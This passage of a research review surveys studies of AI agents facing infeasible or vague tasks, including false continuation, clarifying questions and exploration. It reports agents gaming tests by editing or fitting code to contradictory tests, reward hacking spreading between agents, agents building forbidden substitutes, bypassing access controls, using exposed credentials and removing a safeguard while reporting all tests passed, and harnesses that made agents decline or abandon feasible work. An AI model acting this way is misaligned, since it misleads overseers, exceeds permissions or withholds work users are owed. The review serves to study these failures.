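Cheng and colleagues also give a table that, according to its caption, counts the infeasible tasks each model completed correctly. They take these completions as a sign that the models had memorised answers to public tests. GPT-5.5's counts for the four collections are 106, 39, 40 and 38. But these equal the numbers of tasks that GPT-5.5 carried on with (23.8% of 445, 13.0% of 300, 21.7% of 184 and 35.5% of 107). The other eight models' counts also match the rates at which they carried on.

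If the caption is right, every run that carried on reached a correct answer, either because the missing tools were unnecessary or because the model already knew the answer. Many users would have been glad that it didn't stop. Its only fault would have been breaking the instruction not to use its own knowledge in place of a missing tool. There would also have been no failed runs from which to calculate the reported average number of tokens used in carrying on until the task failed.

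If the table counts only the runs that carried on, the rates of false continuation are still valid, but the only evidence of memorisation is the 100 cases that the researchers read by hand. In 91 of them, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. Some of those answers may have been harmless, because a model would also have counted as carrying on if it suggested an outside service or described the problem in words that the scoring didn't classify as a refusal.

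The caption is almost certainly wrong. With every tool available, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 17% (about 28) of the 165 original tasks in τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks. It is very unlikely to have completed 106 of 107 with essential tools missing. The rates therefore measure how often models failed to stop as instructed, but not how often this left a user worse off.

The τ-bench figures also raise a doubt about how the infeasible tasks were made. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks that all three of their original models had completed, which left 107 from τ-bench. But in the main evaluation, GPT-5.5 completed about 32 τ-bench tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 27. Perhaps the researchers counted success more loosely when they collected the original runs, or allowed several attempts. The human check makes this less serious, since a task without its essential tools is infeasible whether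 or not any model completed it with them.

### Planning problems with no solution

Researchers can avoid doubts about labels by defining a task formally. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on 50 planning problems in plain English, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. Each problem had a hidden version in a planning language, which states exactly what each action requires and changes, so a program could check every step. Ten of the problems had no solution. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city.

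The models correctly declared a problem unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and at least 13 of those were on a single problem, in which a robot could never pick anything up. They wrongly called a solvable problem unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts, but they rarely gave that answer at all. With its best prompt, GPT-4o solved 78% of the solvable problems but recognised just three of the ten unsolvable ones, so skill at finding plans did not come with much skill at noticing when none existed.

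When the models worked as agents, taking one action at a time, they looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to look when unsure. Most attempts at unsolvable problems ended when the agent tried an action the rules did not allow. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, did not help, and agents with one recognised none of the unsolvable problems.

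All four models are old. The researchers chose GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each because these do not reason at length before answering, and current models would probably do much better. The problems are also unusually hard to recognise as infeasible because no error message identifies the blocker, so a model has to work out that no sequence of actions will succeed.

### Scoring recognition and action separately

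In a Salesforce study, Chen and colleagues examined what an agent does once it has recognised a blocker. They altered command-line tasks and requests to a simulated shop so that nobody could properly complete them, and kept the feasible originals for comparison. They scored GPT-5.5 on a four-step scale, shown here for the request to recover eleven records when only five existed.

| Step | What the agent has to do |
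|---|---|
| M0 | Identify the blocker: only five records ever existed |
| M1 | Avoid inventing the other six |
| M2 | Formally abandon the task, by writing a file set aside for this |
| M3 | Give the correct reason for abandoning it |

The strict score requires all four steps, and the agent has to write the file itself. Chen and colleagues added the second requirement because an agent could otherwise get credit for a file the harness wrote. In one test, they let the harness write the file after inspecting the environment. It produced files for 53 of 64 blocked tasks, and the agent wrote none of them.

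On the command-line tasks, the agent identified the blocker in 54 of 64 cases (84.4%) but passed all four steps in only 26 (40.6%). The 28 cases that make up the difference include one in which the agent invented six records and another in which it told the user about the problem in its final message but did not write the file. The agent therefore identified a blocker and continued anyway in at most 44% of cases.

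Chen and colleagues then tried to raise the score by changing only the harness. In each of eight rounds, another copy of GPT-5.5 read the results and proposed three new versions, and the researchers kept whichever version scored best. When they rewarded only correct handling of blocked tasks, the strict score on command-line tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. In a separate search, they also rewarded completing feasible tasks. The strict score rose from 53.1% to 76.6%, and feasible completions rose from 55.8% to 72.1%.

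These are scores on the tasks that the search had used to choose the harness. On new retail tasks, 32 blocked and 32 feasible, the gains mostly vanished:

| Harness | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks completed | Feasible tasks declined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial | 8 | 19 | 0 |
| Chosen for blocked tasks only | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Chosen for both | 10 | 19 | 0 |

Rewarding abstention alone brought no improvement on new blocked tasks, and the completion rate on feasible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. The agent declined none of the feasible tasks but failed more of them, so a developer who monitored only refusals would have missed the drop. Chen and colleagues could not establish why it happened, and they ran each task only once, so the true drop may be smaller.

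On the command-line tasks, this kind of reward did lead to some refusals of feasible tasks. Over three runs of 45 feasible tasks, the harness chosen for its results on blocked tasks alone declined 4.4% and solved 55.6%. The harness chosen for its results on both blocked and feasible tasks declined 0.7% and solved 63.7%.

When asked once, in neutral terms, to reconsider, the agent corrected 58% of its wrong judgments about feasibility on the retail tasks and reversed only 2.5% of its right ones. On the command-line tasks, the request rescued none of the runs in which the agent had failed to abandon a blocked task.

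### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) scores agents on infeasible tasks without judging what they wrote. It takes programming tasks that come with automatic tests and changes the tests to contradict the description. In one task, the correct count for a range of numbers is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agents were told to follow the description, so they could pass only by disobeying, for example by changing the tests or fitting their code to them. The benchmark therefore counts every pass as a violation.

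A language model made the changes. For tasks from large software projects, the researchers then ran the known correct solution and the unmodified program against each altered test, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed value and 3.4% of those with two contradictory tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the large tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short, single-file tasks with one changed value. Its pass rate also depended on the prompt. On short tasks with contradictory tests, it passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On large tasks, a similar change to the prompt lowered the pass rate only from 66% to 54%.

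Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised success on the original, feasible tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised violations on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. An agent that keeps trying after honest attempts fail has more chances to cheat.

The altered tests do not always contradict the task description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) examined 349 tasks made in much the same way and found that 51 of the altered tests concerned behaviour that the description never specified. An agent could pass some of these without contradicting anything it had been told. The true violation rates might therefore be somewhat lower than reported, but this cannot explain rates above 50%.

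In more recent experiments, the rate at which agents cheat on impossible tasks varies widely, and one sentence in the instructions can change it several times over. Biyani and Dvijotham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol violated the instructions on 81% of large tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, broke the rule when they worked alone on programming problems with one faulty test. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) broke it. When agents could see that a teammate's violation had been accepted, 94% did. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see such an example.

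### Proving a conflict before work begins

The results so far come from agents that have already started the task. Biyani and Dvijotham built a probe, SpecGuard, that looks for a contradiction between the description and the tests before any agent works on the code.

SpecGuard divides the work among three agents. The first reads the description and the existing code and writes a specification of what the program should do in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. It cannot see the tests, because a faulty test might influence what it writes. The second translates the tests into Lean, and the third matches each test's inputs to the specification. Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both the specification and the tests. If none could, it produces a proof that anyone can check without trusting the models. In other cases, SpecGuard may still report a conflict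 it found by running the specification, or answer "inconclusive".

In the main experiment, SpecGuard proved a conflict in up to 51.1% of altered tasks and detected one, with or without proof, in up to 72.8%. These two figures come from different models. The table compares SpecGuard, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with a simpler method that had the same model read and judge each task five times and took the majority verdict.

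| Verdict | SpecGuard | Model's own judgment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Altered task: conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Altered task: no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered task: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Original task: conflict (false alarm) | 6.0% | 2.3% |

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard wrongly clears fewer conflicts than the simpler method, 8.1% compared with 39.8%. It doesn't find more conflicts, but it returns "inconclusive" on a third of altered tasks, while the simpler method always gave a definite verdict. SpecGuard's advantage therefore depends on what happens after an inconclusive result. If the agent starts work anyway, SpecGuard lets slightly more conflicts through than the simpler method. A person who reviews every reported conflict and every inconclusive case will see about 92% of the altered tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

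If 20 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict, SpecGuard would flag about 11 of them, along with 59 sound tasks. Since most flags would be false alarms, a flag gives an agent good reason to ask the user a question but little reason to refuse the work. The check costs $0.26 per task, which is small compared with the damage an agent can do by working around a faulty test. In one case, an agent removed a security safeguard that the task had asked it to preserve, then reported that every test passed.

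A proof shows only that the two translations contradict each other. Biyani and Dvijotham read 60 of the specifications behind successful proofs and judged 52 to be faithful to the task. They also tried SpecGuard on 22 genuine conflicts from public software projects. It found nine and proved eight of those, judged one to be free of conflict, and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

### From seeing a blocker to acting on it

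Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who are separate from the Salesforce researchers, measured in *Knowing When to Stop* how long agents continue after they have enough evidence to stop. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and added faults, such as a folder that the agent has no permission to change. For each fault, they listed in advance the observations that would show that the agent needs outside help. With the locked folder, the agent must have an edit refused, and must also either check who owns the folder or be refused when it tries to change the permissions. A program then found the step at which the agent had made all the required observations.

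Under lasting faults of this kind, the eight models gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and in 34.0% of runs they continued to the 80-step limit. They could have stopped at any point by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. In about 4% of runs the agent tried something unsafe, such as getting around access controls, always after it had gathered enough evidence.

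The 98.6% figure shows that the agent had the evidence, but the agent may not have connected it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that seldom asked for help. They added a monitor to the harness that detected the telltale pattern of errors and reminded the model to review what work was still possible. Requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs, and success on unblocked tasks hardly changed. Failing to connect the evidence was therefore part of the problem, but even with the reminder, the model did not ask for help in most blocked runs.

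Other agents state what is blocking them, and even the rule that applies, before they carry on. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a project report from Uppsala University, describes agents setting up software that needed a package they could not obtain. One agent wrote that it was forbidden to build a substitute and should report that the setup was impossible. It then reconsidered, described a substitute as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires", and built one. This text may not reveal why the agent acted as it did, but it shows that the agent had registered the rule. In OpenAI's account of its July 2026 incident, an agent similarly acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorised, and the activity went on.

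An agent that judges feasibility better does not necessarily act better. In the Salesforce study, the harness chosen for blocked tasks alone made the agent's stated estimates on new retail tasks much better at separating feasible from blocked ones, raising the AUROC from 0.631 to 0.858. But the agent handled only 8 of the 32 blocked tasks correctly, the same number as before.

Several researchers have tried giving agents an explicit way out:

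| What the researchers added | Models | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Option to flag the task for a person (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | Violations | 54% | 9% |
| The same option | o3 | Violations | 49% | 12% |
| Tool for requesting help, with instructions (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) | Eight models | Runs that used up all their steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Tool for reporting problems, with general instructions (Matter) | Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | Substitutes built | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
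| The same tool, a specific rule and an automatic stop (Matter) | Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | Substitutes built | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The tool made no difference in Matter's first test because neither model used it. The tool's instructions listed kinds of problems to report, but missing packages were not on the list. Chen, Zhao and colleagues told their agents to use the tool for lasting faults they could not fix themselves, which was exactly the situation the agents faced. An agent apparently needs to know that it may stop for the particular problem it has.

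Matter's results also suggest that forbidding a workaround is not always enough to make an agent stop. With a specific rule in its prompt but no reporting tool, Qwen3.5-Plus built a substitute in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the step limit. When it also had the tool, and the harness ended the run after a report, it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna needed only the rule. These samples are small and cover only two missing packages. In Repo2Run, an existing harness, the remedy eliminated substitutes only after Matter also replaced a prompt that stressed passing the tests.

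Models differ in how much help they need. Zhong and colleagues found that the option to flag a task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. In the experiment by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps even without the tool, but they made about ten unnecessary calls. With the tool, GPT-5.6 Terra asked for help in 93.7% of blocked runs and Qwen3-Coder-30B in 19.7%.

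Giving agents a way out can also encourage them to give up too soon. None of Matter's agents used it on a control task they could complete. But in the study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, ten runs ended in a request for help over a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were GPT-5.6 Terra's, and its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Instructions to retry before asking might prevent most of these requests.

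An agent that stops at the right moment may still not tell the user everything it has done. Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate more than 3,000 requests for help from agents. Nearly all described the blocker and what the agent needed, but 35.7% lacked a full account of what the agent had already changed or tested. Someone taking over the task would have to read the trace to find out.

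A way out also helps little if the agent does not notice the blocker. Chen, Zhao and colleagues mostly introduced faults that showed up in error messages. In the Salesforce study's retail tasks, the agent could detect some blockers only by comparing records, as with the order that belonged to somebody else. Eleven of the new tasks had blockers of this kind, and the agent handled none of them correctly with any of the three harnesses.

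## Experiments on exploring or asking before acting

An agent has to read both an order and the customer's account to notice that the order belongs to somebody else. Several research groups have varied how much an agent learns before it commits, and measured the benefits and drawbacks of the extra information. Nearly all of their tasks are feasible, so the results, like those on self-prediction, provide little evidence about whether an agent can recognise an infeasible task.

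### Giving an agent the odds

Ding and colleagues used the file-reading task described earlier to test whether an agent adapts its investigation to how much each step reduces its reward. The agent has to answer a question from the file, such as which user has the highest score. It doesn't know the column separator (comma, semicolon or tab), the kind of quotation mark, or whether there is a header row to skip, so the file could have any of 12 formats. Four settings vary the penalty for running code relative to testing a single feature of the format. At the lowest setting, two runs reduce the reward as much as one test, and at the highest, one run reduces it as much as four tests.

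The file's name hints at its format; a name containing "tsv", for example, makes tabs more likely. Ding and colleagues trained a tiny separate model to turn names into probabilities, and added these to the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The most likely option for a feature was right 67% of the time. If the features are independent, the most likely format is right about 30% of the time, so guessing is a reasonable first step when runs use few resources.

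The researchers also trained two versions of the agent with reinforcement learning, which has a model practise a task and strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward.

| | Tests per task | Runs per task | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompt with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
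| Reinforcement learning with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Without the probabilities, the model always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, however small the penalty for an attempt. Reinforcement learning raised its reward but did not change this. When given the probabilities, the model sometimes tried its best guess first, but less often as the penalty for an attempt grew.

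The gain in reward was only about 0.01 in both comparisons. For the trained agents, it was statistically significant only at the two settings where a run was penalized no more than a test. A fixed rule that used the same probabilities and always tried the most likely format first did about as well as the trained agent at every setting except the one with the heaviest penalty. An agent with good probability estimates may therefore need little skill at weighing them.

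Inaccurate probability estimates led to lower rewards than no estimates. Reinforcement learning without estimates earned an average reward of 0.259. When Ding and colleagues swapped the probabilities of the right and wrong options in 40% of the predictions, the average reward was 0.251, although they say that noisy estimates still help. With confidently wrong estimates, it was 0.203.

In a second task, the model answered questions about obscure facts, either from memory or after looking them up. A lookup multiplied the reward by a number *g* between 0.1 and 0.65, so it was worthwhile when

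g × (chance of being right after a lookup) > chance of being right from memory.

The model's stated confidence was no use for this comparison, because its calibration error was 0.618. The model answered correctly from memory only 23% of the time, so an error that large implies an average stated confidence of roughly 84%. Looking up the answer raised its accuracy to about 58%, but even the mildest discount reduces the value of a lookup to 0.38. A model that acted on its stated confidence would therefore almost never look anything up.

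Recalibrating the model's confidence on past questions cut the calibration error to 0.029. With the corrected figure in its prompt, the model received an average reward of 0.293 per question, compared with 0.283 for an ordinary prompt. Reward improved much less than calibration because the model with the ordinary prompt rarely used its confidence as a number. It tended to answer if it had a plausible answer and to look the question up otherwise.

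Ding and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B play the game in which one of several boxes holds a prize. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when given the probabilities and in 23% without them. With reasoning turned off, it did so in only 20% of games, even when given the probabilities. This fits Barkan and colleagues' conclusion that models decide fairly sensibly once they have an estimate, and that the estimate is the weak point.

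### Exploring before the task is known

An agent could also learn about its surroundings before it gets a task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore three simulated environments for up to 100 steps. The environments were a household, a world for science experiments, and a crafting game with hidden recipes. After exploring, the agent wrote a summary of what it had found, received its task, and worked with the summary in its prompt, a procedure they call Explore-then-Act.

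To measure exploration separately from success, the researchers listed in advance the facts that a competent agent should discover, such as which rooms it can reach and which containers open. Coverage is the share of these facts the agent finds, so an agent that discovers 12 of 40 has a coverage of 30%. The researchers then gave each agent's summary to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared the model's success with and without the summary.

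| Explorer | Coverage | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained only on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained only on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Training that rewarded only completed tasks made both Qwen models explore less. Such training gives no credit for learning anything the current task does not require. For Qwen3-4B, most of the drop came from the science world and the crafting game. In the household, its coverage fell only from 35.5% to 32.8%.

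Summaries from the weaker explorers did slightly more harm than good, although differences of a point or two may be noise. Coverage did not predict the harm, since Qwen3-4B explored less after training but its summaries did less harm.

Ye and colleagues then trained models on one exploration session for every five tasks, rewarding exploration by coverage. Qwen3-4B completed 73.9% of tasks after training on tasks alone. After mixed training, it completed 77.2% when it started immediately and 79.5% when it explored first. More than half of the improvement came without an exploration phase, apparently because the model had learned to investigate as it worked. In failed runs, the agent trained only on tasks repeated itself in 63.4% of its actions and never recovered from an error. After mixed training, it repeated itself in 24.9% of its actions and recovered from 20.1% of errors.

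Up to 100 steps is a lot of exploration for a gain of 2.3 percentage points, and the researchers did not test whether the agent would have gained as much by spending those steps on the task. Shortening the phase does not help, because ten steps of exploration lowered success. An agent without a task cannot tell which facts will matter. Exploring first makes more sense when many tasks share an environment. For example, a shop could let an agent study its order system once, preferably on a copy, and reuse the notes for thousands of requests.

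### Planning on facts or on assumptions

An agent can skip investigating and instead make assumptions about what it has not seen. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, measured the effect of such assumptions in a game where an agent fetches a coin from one of nine rooms. The agent knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only as far as it has seen, perhaps into the next unexplored room, then looks around and extends the plan. An aggressive agent assumes a layout, plans the whole route, and replans when the game rejects a move.

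Some of the aggressive agents also received statistics about the layouts, for example that one particular room lies west of another 83% of the time. The table averages results across Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each approach solved at least 99 of the 100 problems with every model.

| Approach | Calls to the model | Failed attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conservative | 4.4 | 0.04 |
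| Aggressive | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Aggressive at first, conservative after some failures, with statistics | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The better approach depends on how much a failed attempt costs compared with a call to the model. Without statistics, the aggressive agent does better on these averages only if a failure costs less than about a fifth of a call. With statistics, it beats the conservative agent as long as a failure costs less than about 1.2 calls. The mixed approach costs the least when a failure costs between 0.7 and 1.5 calls. Above 1.5 calls, the agent should be conservative.

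Few failures outside a game have such minor consequences. When the game rejects a move, the agent stays where it is and reads an error message. An agent that guesses which of two customers named Maria Lopez wants a refund may get no error message, because the system will refund either one. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning for tasks like browsing a familiar website, where the agent can undo a wrong click, and conservative planning for tasks like running a laboratory protocol.

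The comparison favours the aggressive agents in one respect. The statistics were exactly right, because the researchers had calculated them from the test problems, and the conservative agents were not given them. The researchers did not test an agent that used the statistics only to decide where to look first, which might have done better than either kind.

The models also treated the statistics almost as facts. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote a formal description of the building and a separate program planned the route. Gemini 3 Flash's descriptions contradicted information it already had more often when it was given the statistics (0.79 failures per problem) than when it wasn't (0.47). Sometimes it included a likely connection that it had already observed to be missing. If the statistics had been wrong, the agent would presumably have been slow to detect the error.

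In a household game without statistics, the models could rely on common sense about where people keep things. When they wrote their own plans, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 3.7 calls and 2.8 failures with the aggressive approach, and 5.8 calls and 0.7 failures with the conservative one. The two approaches therefore break even when a failure is as bad as about one extra call. Common sense helped the agents nearly as much as the statistics had.

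A cautious agent also needs an accurate record of what it has seen. With DeepSeek-Flash, the conservative agent that wrote formal descriptions of the nine rooms failed about 1.6 times per problem. Nearly all of these failures happened because it gave the wrong current location, typically by copying the starting room.

### Settling for an early success

An agent that does investigate may stop as soon as it finds something fairly good. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests for this mistake with three games. In each, the agent has a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best result it finds as a share of the best possible result.

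In the first game, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by checking the height at one position at a time. The curve has seven low hills that are easy to find and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In the second, it explores a branching tree where some branches start with good rewards and hardly improve, while others start badly and end much better. In the third, it sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of the conditions are identical and depend on the same four switches, so adjusting the other 11 switches brings steady but small gains.

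For comparison, the researchers wrote a rule of a few lines for each game:

- **Curve:** spend 80% of the queries across the whole range, then search near the best point.
- **Tree:** pick the next position at random, favouring those that follow a high reward.
- **Switches:** try random settings for half the queries, then change one switch at a time from the best setting.

A random setting gets the four important switches right one time in 16. With 48 queries, the third rule tries 24 random settings, which gives it a 79% chance of finding the right combination before it starts making small changes.

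| Game | Simple rule | GPT-5, one run of 48 queries | GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Curve | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Tree | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Switches | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

None of the ten model configurations beat the simple rule in any of these games. JafariRaviz and colleagues examined failed runs by one small model and found that it had used most of its queries around a low hill, followed a poor branch to the end, or changed only a few switches at a time. Extra queries helped the models much less than they helped the rules.

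The rules had an advantage because the people who wrote them knew about the traps. Spending 80% of the queries on a broad search is an obvious choice only to someone who suspects a narrow peak. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and newer models may do better. However, more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored lower in all three games with medium reasoning than with minimal reasoning, falling from 0.77 to 0.58 on the curve.

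Splitting the 48 queries among independent runs often helped, as it did for GPT-5 on the tree, because a model that starts afresh has not yet settled on a hill or a branch. In principle, a single run could do just as well by making the same 48 queries. Restarting seldom helped the programming agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, probably because their attempts at a task mostly ended the same way, whereas the outcome in these games depends heavily on where the agent starts. A developer can find out which case applies by running the same task several times and checking how much the results vary.

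Regular summaries also helped. Every few queries, the researchers replaced the small model's history with an ordered list of its results, a note of the areas it had not explored, and a prompt to consider whether it was stuck. With six summaries, its score on the curve rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries contained only information the model had already seen, but the choice to list unexplored areas was itself a strong hint. A harness for ordinary work could give a similar hint by listing the assumptions an agent has not checked.

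### Asking the user

A question to the user is also a probe, but it takes the user's time as well as the agent's. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the calculation from decision theory to the choice of whether to ask in *Value of Information*, which has the same title as the LessWrong post mentioned earlier. Their agent lists what the user might want, estimates how likely each possibility is, and drafts several questions with a limited set of answers. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts if no question is worth asking.

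Suppose the agent is choosing between a cheap flight with a stop and a direct one, and the right choice is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one nothing. If the agent is 70% sure that the user prefers the cheap flight, booking it is worth 7 on average, so a question that settles the matter is worth 3. If it is 95% sure, the same question is worth only 0.5. A rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would apply the same threshold to a lunch order and a medical diagnosis, despite the different stakes.

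The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and online shopping. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives used the best of nine settings. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward on a mixture of the animal and disease tasks, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

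| Price of a question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 (never asking) |

When the penalty for each question was highest, the method did worse than an agent that never asked anything. The model must have overestimated what it would learn, because with accurate estimates the agent would ask only when a question was worth the penalty, and would not do worse on average. The model's probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, so errors in the disease probabilities would have made questions look especially valuable.

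The method also requires someone to set a value for how much a question burdens the user. The researchers fixed this value in advance, but for real users the burden varies. Someone at the keyboard can answer in seconds, while a question sent at midnight may stop the work until morning.

### Questions about vague software tasks

Agents are more likely to ask too little than too much. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 500 real reports of software problems as vague summaries. Some agents received the full report, some only the summary, and some the summary plus a simulated user who could see the full report. The researchers had to require the last group to ask questions, because the models hardly ever asked any without an explicit instruction.

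Asking raised success by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. When it could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. The extra information did not make the agents quicker. Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it could not.

Real users would probably gain less from such questions. The simulated user answered immediately, never forgot anything and knew which files needed changing, which people reporting a bug often don't know. GPT-4o's summaries also left out more technical detail than people's vague reports usually do.

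Some of the questions wasted time. In about a fifth of the tasks, Qwen 3 Coder asked where the relevant files were, then searched the project for them anyway. It solved slightly fewer of these tasks (52%) than of the others (55%). A better question is about something the agent cannot find out for itself, such as what the user wants the program to do.

Agents also need to recognize when a question is unnecessary. When the models could decide whether to ask, most could not reliably tell vague reports from complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. These models are now old, but a test of newer ones would still need both complete and vague reports.

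In a follow-up study, *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined which questions are worth asking. Removing some of the information from a report cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages seemed to matter most, followed by details of how to make the change, then a description of the correct behaviour. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative. It is plausible, though, because an error message often names the file and line where a program failed.

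The user also has to be able to answer the agent's questions. A user can say which web address appears in an error message, but is unlikely to know which part of the program's internal error handling failed. The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were both useful and answerable. An agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with questions from either CLARITI or GPT-5, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse, because irrelevant answers cluttered the agent's prompt.

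Both studies judged the questions by whether the task succeeded, so a weak programmer could make a good question look useless. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has an agent question a simulated client before it may write any software, and separately scores what the agent has learned about the requirements and whether the finished software works. A developer can then see whether a project failed for lack of information or lack of skill.

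The agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes this from asking a question and from showing no sign of noticing that anything is missing. Stating an assumption suits work that the agent can easily redo. If a report covers the wrong decade, the user can spot the stated assumption and ask for another version. It is of little use when the agent has already done something hard to undo, such as cancelling a flight.

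Agents seem particularly unlikely to ask about limits on what they may do. In *AM-Bench* (2026), they made few requests for clarification when users left these limits unclear, and the estimated improvement in compliance was small. The researchers advise users to state the limits beforehand, for example by distinguishing permission to read a report from permission to open the records behind it. They have not tested this advice, but following it takes only one sentence, and the agent that found an administrator's password would have needed such an instruction.

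### Investigating too much

An agent can also keep investigating when it should act. Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues described an early form of this in *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025). They scored about 4,000 runs by programming agents on how much the agent relied on long internal reasoning instead of trying something and checking the result. Runs with higher scores succeeded less often. Hard tasks might cause both long reasoning and failure, but choosing the lowest-scoring of several solutions to the same task also improved success, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone.

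A more recent example comes from Ding and colleagues' experiment on obscure facts. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B looked up 97.7% of the questions, almost regardless of the price. It answered 61.9% correctly, compared with 50.1% when it reasoned first and looked up fewer. A test that counted only correct answers would therefore have ranked the model higher without reasoning, even though it earned less per question (0.244 instead of 0.283) because many of the lookups cost more than they were worth.

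In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small models when to stop gathering information. In their main experiment, one model plays a doctor questioning a patient. After each answer, a second model decides whether to continue or to stop and request a diagnosis from a third.

The training examples come in pairs. The researchers found conversations in which one answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that point "stop". They then replaced the last question and answer with a less useful exchange, which left the chance below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue". The two conversations are otherwise identical, so the model cannot learn to tell them apart by length or tone. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision, and the model learned to produce one before deciding.

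The model trained on pairs chose stopping points that led to more correct diagnoses than a fixed rule that asked the same number of questions on average. The untrained model and a model trained on unpaired examples did no better than the fixed rule. The model trained on unpaired examples had mostly learned to stop when a conversation became long. On skin diseases, which the training had not covered, those two models did worse than the fixed rule, while the model trained on pairs still did better, but by a smaller margin. In a similar experiment on competition mathematics, training on pairs improved accuracy and shortened the reasoning.

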